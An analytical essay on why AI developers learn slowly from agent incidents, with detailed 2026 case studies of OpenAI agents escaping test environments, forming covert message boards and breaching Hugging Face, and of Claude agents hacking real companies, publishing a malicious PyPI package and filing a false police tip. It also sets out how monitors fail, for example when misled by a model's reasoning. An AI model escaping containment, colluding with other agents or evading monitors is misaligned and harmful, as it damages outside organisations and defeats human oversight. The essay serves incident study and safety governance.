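# Why lessons from AI incidents spread slowly: human and organisational limits on putting safety measures in place

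## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, engineers have long made machines safer by investigating failures, finding the cause, and changing the design or the procedure. The companies that train AI models now face the same task, and some people who follow them closely worry that they will do it too slowly. In their view, human and organisational limits slow learning from failures, the abilities of AI systems grow faster than those limits loosen, and learning falls further behind as incidents multiply.

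In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) warned against treating the breach as OpenAI's problem alone. He wrote that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, the rival company he runs. He thought every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) should act as if the breach had happened to it. His advice assumes, correctly, that a repair at one company does not protect the others. OpenAI can fix a flaw in its own test environment while a similar flaw remains at a competitor until someone there hears about the problem, suspects that it applies to them too, and looks for it.

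### Terms

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers often run evaluations with some safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. A *safeguard* is any technical or procedural measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an incident, such as a filter on a model's output or a rule that two people must approve a risky test. *Containment* means the technical barriers that keep an agent inside its test or training environment, such as a block on internet access.

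A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a test runs for a week with an open route to the internet and no agent happens to use it, that is a near miss. If an agent does use the route, the event is an incident even if nobody is harmed, because the agent has acted outside its limits. Brundage and colleagues, in a 2020 report excerpted in Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues' guide to incident reporting, define incidents more broadly, as any undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm", which includes near misses. The distinction is useful because reporting rules tend to make it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to events during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of its own models.

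A *lesson* is a finding from an incident that would change how people build, test, run or supervise a system. For example, "Agents can get out through the service that installs software, so somebody should monitor that service" would be a lesson, while the news that an agent got out would not.

### Five steps and what runs short at each

Between the event and a safer system lie five steps: notice, decide, explain and fix, transfer, retain.

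To *notice* an event, somebody has to pick it out of everything else that is going on, and attention is scarce. People can miss a problem even when reports of it are on file. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of technological disasters with AI in mind, describes the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators trusted the design so much that they discounted one incident after another.

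The next step, to *decide*, requires authority. Engineers repeatedly warned that launching the space shuttle Challenger at temperatures below the range its rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure. Kroll and colleagues write that pressure at NASA and at the contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. They argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. They list a safety review without veto power as one AI counterpart.

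To *explain and fix* a failure, people must find the cause, build a safeguard and show that it works, all of which takes engineering time. Late projects are short of time, and managers tend to make it up by cutting safety margins. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the planned overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost the ship.

*Transfer* is the use of a lesson on another system, team or company. It depends on trust because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, the company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else gets the information. A company that receives an account must also trust that it is reasonably complete before assigning engineers to act on it.

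Last, an organisation has to *retain* the lesson after the people who learned it have left. Written procedures do this poorly. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, point out that a manual usually records what to do but seldom the case in which doing it went wrong. In one well-known study, copier technicians kept knowledge of such cases alive by telling each other war stories. Li and Zhao also warn that durable records with names attached can make people less candid about failure, so a company that keeps better records may weaken the trust it needs for the other steps.

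For any one lesson, the steps happen roughly in order, so the slowest step limits how quickly the lesson is put into practice. If a company's warnings are held up until a manager deals with them, hiring more engineers will not help.

### Correcting the action or the assumption

People can differ in how much they learn from an event, as well as how quickly. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished *single-loop learning*, in which people correct an action, from *double-loop learning*, in which they revise the assumption that led to it. Li and Zhao apply the distinction to AI with a customer service example. A company's script tells staff to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer, who only wants to know the amount of a refund, gets angrier with each expression of sympathy. The single-loop response is to add a rule against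 empathising in such cases. The double-loop response is to see that the script assumed every upset customer wants acknowledgement, and to have staff first find out what the customer wants.

The new rule is quicker to write and handles the next identical complaint, but it doesn't help the customer who wants a replacement. Li and Zhao describe organisations that respond to each AI failure with another prohibition or guardrail and never ask whether their understanding of the problem is incomplete. To outsiders, these organisations seem to learn quickly.

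Something similar happens in AI training. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents three lectures by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, reports in its introduction that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. The penalty corrects an action but doesn't change the method of training models towards high scores, which, on Christiano's account, causes the cheating.

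Double-loop learning can also go wrong. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed how exposed the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed because of that exposure. Some AI companies have also recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier risk thresholds, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a revision may reflect a better understanding of the risk, or the company may have moved the threshold because it was inconvenient.

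### Three premises

The claim that learning will fall behind is assembled from several arguments, whose authors do not agree on everything. Amodei comes near to the whole of it when he asks developers to pace capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Christiano speaks to the first two steps: Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. Kroll and colleagues write about organisations, and have little patience with talk of future superhuman systems. Put together, the arguments rest on three premises:

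1. Each of the five steps has limited capacity.
2. That capacity grows slowly.
3. Incidents become more frequent or more severe as AI systems become more capable.

All three are empirical, though the first is nearly trivial if it means only that no company has unlimited staff. It becomes interesting if it means that lessons are delayed because people lack attention, authority, time, trust or memory. There would be strong evidence against it if a developer's own monitoring caught nearly all its incidents, working fixes followed within days, and those fixes reached other companies soon after.

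Another objection to the first premise accepts the delay but denies that capacity explains it. Much of the disaster record supports this objection. Kroll and colleagues stress that people inside the organisations often knew the hazards beforehand and did not act. Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, similarly complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). If he is right, the shortage is partly a budget decision that companies could reverse. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are less hopeful about what a bigger budget would achieve. They conclude from the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident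 and the 737 MAX crashes that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe.

"Slowly" in the second premise has to mean slowly compared with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts AI models, which went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with political institutions, which he likens to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a day to say hello. His comparison is about governments and applies less to a security team, which can hire people and buy tools next month. The relevant measure is the *learning lag*, the time from the first sign of a failure to a safeguard that someone has shown to work. If learning lags shrank as fast as capabilities grew, the second premise would be false. AI itself might bring this about if more capable models were also better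 at reading records and drafting fixes. But *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions which rely on AI will lose some of their ability to detect, contest and correct errors.

The third premise is hard to refute because of its "or". A critic would have to show that neither the number of incidents nor their severity rises as models improve. The available counts are weak evidence. Cuthbertson's April 2025 article, *It's going to take a catastrophic event*, gives a record 253 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, but more users and more press coverage would push that number up even if each system were becoming safer. The argument about severity is better, but it is conditional. Amodei reasons that agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. That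 conclusion fails if developers make models better behaved as they make them more capable. Barkett and colleagues expect organisations to drift towards failure however capable the systems become, so their worry doesn't depend on this premise, though the claim that learning falls *further* behind does.

Growth rates matter more here than starting positions. Suppose a company has *a* incidents a year and can handle *b*, with *b* larger than *a*. Incidents double every *A* years and capacity doubles every *B* years. If incidents double faster than capacity, they overtake it after log₂(*b*/*a*) ÷ (1/*A* − 1/*B*) years. In an invented example, capacity starts at eight times the number of incidents and doubles every two years. Incidents overtake it after six years if they double every year, and after two years if they double every six months. If capacity doubles at least as fast as incidents, they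 never overtake it.

The formula is too pessimistic because it treats every incident as a separate piece of work. A hundred incidents with one cause may need only one fix, if somebody recognises the common cause. Double-loop learning can therefore reduce the number of lessons people need as well as improve their quality.

### The case for learning by gradual deployment

Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from accidents rather than by thinking hard before the first flight. Kroll and colleagues cite the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood" to show how often people enforce a precaution only after a disaster. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes the same history more favourably, saying that dangerous industries still make mistakes but stay safe because they preserve ways to report them, learn from them and recover.

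The same reasoning leads to gradual deployment. Nobody can foresee everything a model will do among millions of users, as Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledged in 2023 in a passage that Stein-Perlman and colleagues reproduce. So a developer should release a slightly stronger model, watch it, fix what breaks, and then release the next. Failures then happen while the systems are still weak enough for them to do little harm, and regulators and the public can adjust a little at a time. A developer that held everything back for years would meet all the surprises at once. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told a Singapore conference that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the world, so evidence has to keep coming from monitoring and incident reports after release (Computer Weekly, *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*). The Singapore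 Consensus also credits trial and error with some of what people now understand about running AI systems safely, while noting that audits of organisations' safety remain uncommon.

Some of the best support for this view comes from Amodei, even though he wants to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and that rivals almost always take more interest in a responsible practice after a few job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.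 He is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. Still, he clearly accepts that people learn from real systems. He wants more time between one system and the next, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Gradual deployment works if small failures come before large ones, if lessons from a weaker model still hold for a stronger one, and if people have time to finish the five steps before the next release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has little confidence in the first condition. He told the Singapore audience that the public would demand an end to the technology after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He also said that developers should have to provide evidence of safety before use, as they do in medicine and aviation.

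GovAI describes several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke out of testing environments. Releasing models gradually lets a developer control what its customers encounter, but its own staff run the newest models first. Even with a cautious release schedule, what an agent can reach during an evaluation depends on how well it is contained.

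## Finding incidents in the records of AI agents

When an agent gets out of its test environment, the evidence is in the *transcript*, the log of what the agent wrote, the commands it issued and the replies it received, but someone has to read the transcript to find it. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, each run of its model Claude took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. One transcript has more than 2,000 actions, and the agent began targeting a real company only after action 1,800, so a reviewer who stopped halfway would have seen a normal exercise.

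There are also many transcripts to search. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one minute per run, one reader would need more than 9,000 working years to review a billion runs.

The volume of transcripts is a problem partly because the bad ones don't stand out. Many tests of hacking ability are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the developer tells the model to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. An agent that attacks a real company by mistake issues much the same commands as one that attacks the invented company in the exercise. Anthropic tested one such case against a filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, and found that it would have stopped only 7% of the agent's actions. The company suspects this was because the run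 looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

Other incidents look like spam or normal traffic. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, citing six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had gone against their instructions and left data for other agents on ten outside websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. In Australia, ministers learned that OpenAI's agents might have contacted three government sites besides the one an agent had broken into. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that these contacts appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. But in a timeline the same outlet published in December, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those three sites before it broke into the fourth.

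Developers look for incidents in stages. Software flags suspicious transcripts, someone sorts the flags by likely severity, people read the transcripts that look worst, and the company notifies whoever the agent affected. An incident can be missed, or the response to it delayed, at any stage.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by an outside firm,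 Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error that neither company knew about had left access open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, broke into the company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was online, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

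Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Finding the incidents took about a day once the search began. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for roughly three months before anyone had a reason to look at it. Both companies thought the tests had no route to the internet, and a competitor's bad news prompted the check, so a shortage of people to read the records doesn't explain those three months. Anthropic lists ordinary precautions that would have helped expose the problem sooner, such as checking every internet path before a test and watching the logs live. This part of the delay fits the objection that companies fall behind as much because of their choices as because of limited capacity.

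Anthropic relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent looks through the records, because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that was to investigate the incidents. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives 9 September as the date Anthropic published the case.

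In the January run, the agent accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also found a route to the internet, broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent had used up its allowance of text. A monitor that looked for repeated attempts to quit might have caught this run, even if it could not recognise hacking. The agentic search missed the run because it never reached the transcript, so judging transcripts more accurately would not have helped. Putting together a complete set of files for an outsider exposed the gap.

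Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. It did find those four again, which is some evidence that the method works, but they all came from environments built by a single partner, and a different kind of failure might leave different traces.

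Understanding the transcripts took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September the company had re-run the models from several points in the transcripts, with altered evidence, and no longer accepted that explanation. It thought instead that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with the task. Anthropic says that its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis, and that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

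### False alarms and reviewers' time

The 9.2 million flagged transcripts were too many for any team to read. At half an hour each, reading them would have taken more than 2,500 people a full year. Most presumably contained nothing more serious than a web address.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens even with a good monitor. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a month and 20 of them contain a real incident. The monitor catches 95% of the real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It therefore flags 19 real incidents and about 10,000 harmless runs. If *p* is the share of runs with an incident, *s* the share of incidents that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

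*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which here comes to about one in 530. A reviewer who reads 12 flags a day could work for two months without seeing a real one.

Suppose the developer has five reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for reading flags, and each flag takes half an hour. The team can then read 1,200 flags a month. The table compares the monitor just described with a stricter one that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs but catches only 60% of real incidents.

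| Invented example, per month | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Harmless runs flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Hours needed to read every flag | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Incidents the five reviewers find, reading in random order | about 2 | 12 |

With the stricter monitor, the team finds about five times as many incidents because it can read every flag. But the team never sees the other eight incidents, which this monitor does not flag. If the number of runs doubles while the team stays the same size, even the stricter monitor will produce more flags than the team can read.

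A second AI reader could reduce the number of transcripts people have to review. If it threw out 99% of the harmless flags from the sensitive monitor and kept 95% of the real ones, people would have only about 120 transcripts to read, 18 of them correctly flagged. Anthropic arranged its large scan in a similar way, and this approach is a good reply to the claim that human attention must limit how many incidents a company notices. It works only if the second reader doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Anthropic's tests give some reason for doubt. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The monitor rated the activity as permitted because it could see the model's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor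 flagged about half of the actions. But in the incident with the unreleased research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and replies. It caught that incident only when it could see the reasoning, where the model had written about the harm it caused. To catch both incidents, a company would have to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and deal with both sets of flags.

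False alarms also affect which safeguards a company leaves switched on. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks, would have blocked the three incidents it found in July. Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they flag too much, including the instructions for a capture-the-flag exercise, before the agent has done anything.

Monitoring for a narrowly defined event is quicker. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, though it tested them after it knew what to look for. At OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes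 when an agent in training got around network filters on 20 September, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The automatic shut-off then failed.

### From event to notification

Incidents that nobody was watching for took much longer to come to light. The dates below come from statements by the companies or authorities concerned, except for the publication dates of press reports and announcements. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

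| Case | Event | Discovery | Notification of those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three break-ins | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | Between August and 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September (Australia) |
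| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | 19 in August (year disputed), one in May | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October |

The Medicare portal gives researchers statistics from Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicines. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

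The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, counted from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the notification, but in a single time zone it is about 83. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team documented the case, and at least 29 more before the company told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a wrong report wastes the recipient's time, but four weeks is a long time to leave a government server open to the same attack.

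OpenAI then emailed its warning at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. The agency had much the same difficulty as the developer, because it had to pick out one serious message in a channel meant for all kinds of tips.

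In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", in Anthropic's words, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It had been told not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but its instructions didn't mention submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form with an invented sighting of someone near the scene. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic found the submission after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

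A search for break-ins would probably have missed this transcript, because the agent used a public form on a page that its task had led it to. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as those of July and only later for milder ones, including in tests where it had given Claude internet access on purpose, according to a passage from the company reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). OpenAI told ITPro that it also ranks cases by the type and severity of their effect on outsiders, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Dealing with the worst cases first is sensible, but it means the mild ones are dealt with last. Some are also hard to classify. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a run, found in Anthropic's review, in which Mythos 5 obtained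 an access token from a state agency's website and so avoided a fee for the data.

Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's live website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media, citing a department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's Greek report, *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, puts both batches in 2026. Anthropic therefore took more than a year to find the August batch if PJ Media is right, but two months at most if HuffPost is. Anthropic's report doesn't name the agency, but it describes a model that couldn't use the practice version of a government form, found the real site and submitted the form there.

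In every case with reasonably firm dates, more time passed before discovery than between discovery and notification, which supports the view that noticing is a bottleneck. However, the sample is biased because the table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public reports, similarly warns that much more severe incidents may have escaped the companies' notice or gone unreported. It includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent publications about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may reflect what each company publishes more than how its agents behave.

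Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but it suggests that the company doesn't yet trust its monitoring to detect the behaviour in time.

### The "tens of thousands" of episodes

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the companies' models. The total covers much more than break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report lists successful and failed attempts by agents to get around guardrails, escape test environments, hijack websites, set up message boards or write prompts for themselves. According to the summary, most incidents had caused no harm outside the company involved, and some came from tests resembling *red-teaming*,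 in which a developer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

Deliberate tests can produce such episodes quickly. When Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of its July incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 123 of 150 runs (82%). An automated tester was actively trying to provoke these actions, and none of them touched a real system. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape or tamper with its test environment in 1.5% of runs in two evaluations that gave it no other way to complete the task. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce about 10,000 attempts. Axios's sources similarly said that laboratories conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a small percentage of misbehaviour can add up to tens of thousands of cases.

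Confirmed break-ins are far rarer. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even at several times that rate, hundreds of thousands of runs would not produce tens of thousands of break-ins.

The mild cases still matter. Axios's list includes message boards, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Reviewers also spend time on failed attempts, because they have to open the transcript to find out that the attempt failed.

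## From a warning to a decision: the Hugging Face breach

Some people at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Responders came across the messages again in June, and in early July they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before it had found out why this was happening, and four days later agents broke into Hugging Face.

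The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 and the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Times are in UTC.

### From the first message to the shutdown

In training and tests, many of OpenAI's agents could install software from Artifactory, a service the company hosted internally, but had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory served as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

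Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team, or say whom the team told or whether it could have halted a training run. But the people who led the response to a security incident in July were unaware of the message board, so either the team told no one outside it or the news didn't reach them. This did more than delay a response, because in May and June OpenAI was training IM1, its name for the research model that later drove the breach, and it continued while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

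On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They apparently hadn't discovered the administrator access, which OpenAI lists among the findings of its next investigation. But they knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network when they should have been working alone. The word "advised" leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff could have ended the run themselves. They also seem to have had no rule for which agent behaviour required stopping a run, since OpenAI began to write one only after the breach.

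Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found user accounts and programs that agents had installed. This time they clearly had the authority to act. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known vulnerable paths and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. They did not know what others in the company had seen in May and June. So they corrected a software fault but kept the assumption that agents would use the repaired service only to install packages, which is single-loop learning.

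Agents reached the internet again by a different route just after midnight on 8 July, within two days of the rebuild. By that evening they had a new message board. Over the next few days they collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they broke into the company's servers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. OpenAI gives no sign that any of its staff knew about it. Nobody had an alert to act on because OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these tests, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out.

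Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by 20 July. They did this because of what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, before anyone had connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

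On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Part of the evidence that identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers came from Hugging Face.

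### Why nobody stopped the work sooner

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, finds gaps in monitoring and governance. Both descriptions are fair, but neither explains why competent people let the work continue, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Perhaps knowledge was split between teams, or nobody was sure who could stop a run. Perhaps the event was of a kind nobody had prepared for, or stopping would have meant giving up too much.

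OpenAI confirms that the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who ran the response in July each knew only part of what had happened. But the responders who handled the June alert knew about both the message board and the agents' movement through the network, and they still let the run continue. Those running another incident response eight days later didn't have this information. So knowledge wasn't split only between researchers and security staff, and having the facts in one place did not guarantee a decision. The timeline in OpenAI's post omits the June alert, going straight from 26 June to 4 July, and the alert appears only in the longer technical report.

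The evidence for unclear authority is circumstantial. In its plan after the breach, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or terminate work when a model misbehaves, which suggests that not everyone there already knew. However, responders took a whole service offline on 5 July and started shutting down evaluations within an afternoon on 19 July, so some people at OpenAI clearly could stop things. It is unknown whether the team in May or the on-call staff in June could do so.

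OpenAI leans towards the explanation that the event fitted no category, writing that the behaviour of agents can take novel forms that "do not always fit neatly" into its existing types of safety or security incident. This is plausible for ExploitGym, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test appears to be doing its job. The explanation also fits how responders behaved. They acted within hours when they saw a crashed service and accounts that no employee had created, but not when they saw agents leaving each other notes.

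But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because forbidden internet access is hardly a new category and OpenAI did pause for a new kind of failure in another case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company linked its agents to the breach, describes staff using a different model on long tasks. When that model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, OpenAI paused access to it, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

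There is least direct evidence about the cost of stopping. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June and no estimate of what a halt would have cost. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes no employee's reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff thought about cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, has described a company that fixes problems only once they emerge and moves too fast for someone inside to change that. His account makes background pressure more likely, but it concerns the company's culture as a whole. The quick restart on 7 July is equally consistent with pressure and with staff believing they had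 fixed the problem. OpenAI also never intended to release IM1, so no launch date depended on it directly.

Different explanations therefore fit different dates. For the restart on 7 July, it is well documented that knowledge was split among colleagues. For the advice of 27 June, the most likely reason seems to be the lack of an agreed category, perhaps together with doubt about authority. None of this evidence points to a shortage of staff, though people may have lacked the capacity to combine what colleagues knew and turn it into an order.

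The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June, or how many came from hacking tests that were behaving normally. If dozens of similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, letting one more run continue was an understandable decision. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also overstates what OpenAI conceded. The company said that some early signals could have triggered "an earlier response".

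An earlier response might not have been enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so stopping the June run would have prevented the attack only if someone had used the pause to work out what the message board meant. This makes the restart the most important decision in the sequence. Getting it right also required less foresight than the other decisions. By then the leaders of the response knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, which was reason enough to spend more than two days finding out how and why, even if they could not predict an attack on another company.

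### What the outside investigators could examine

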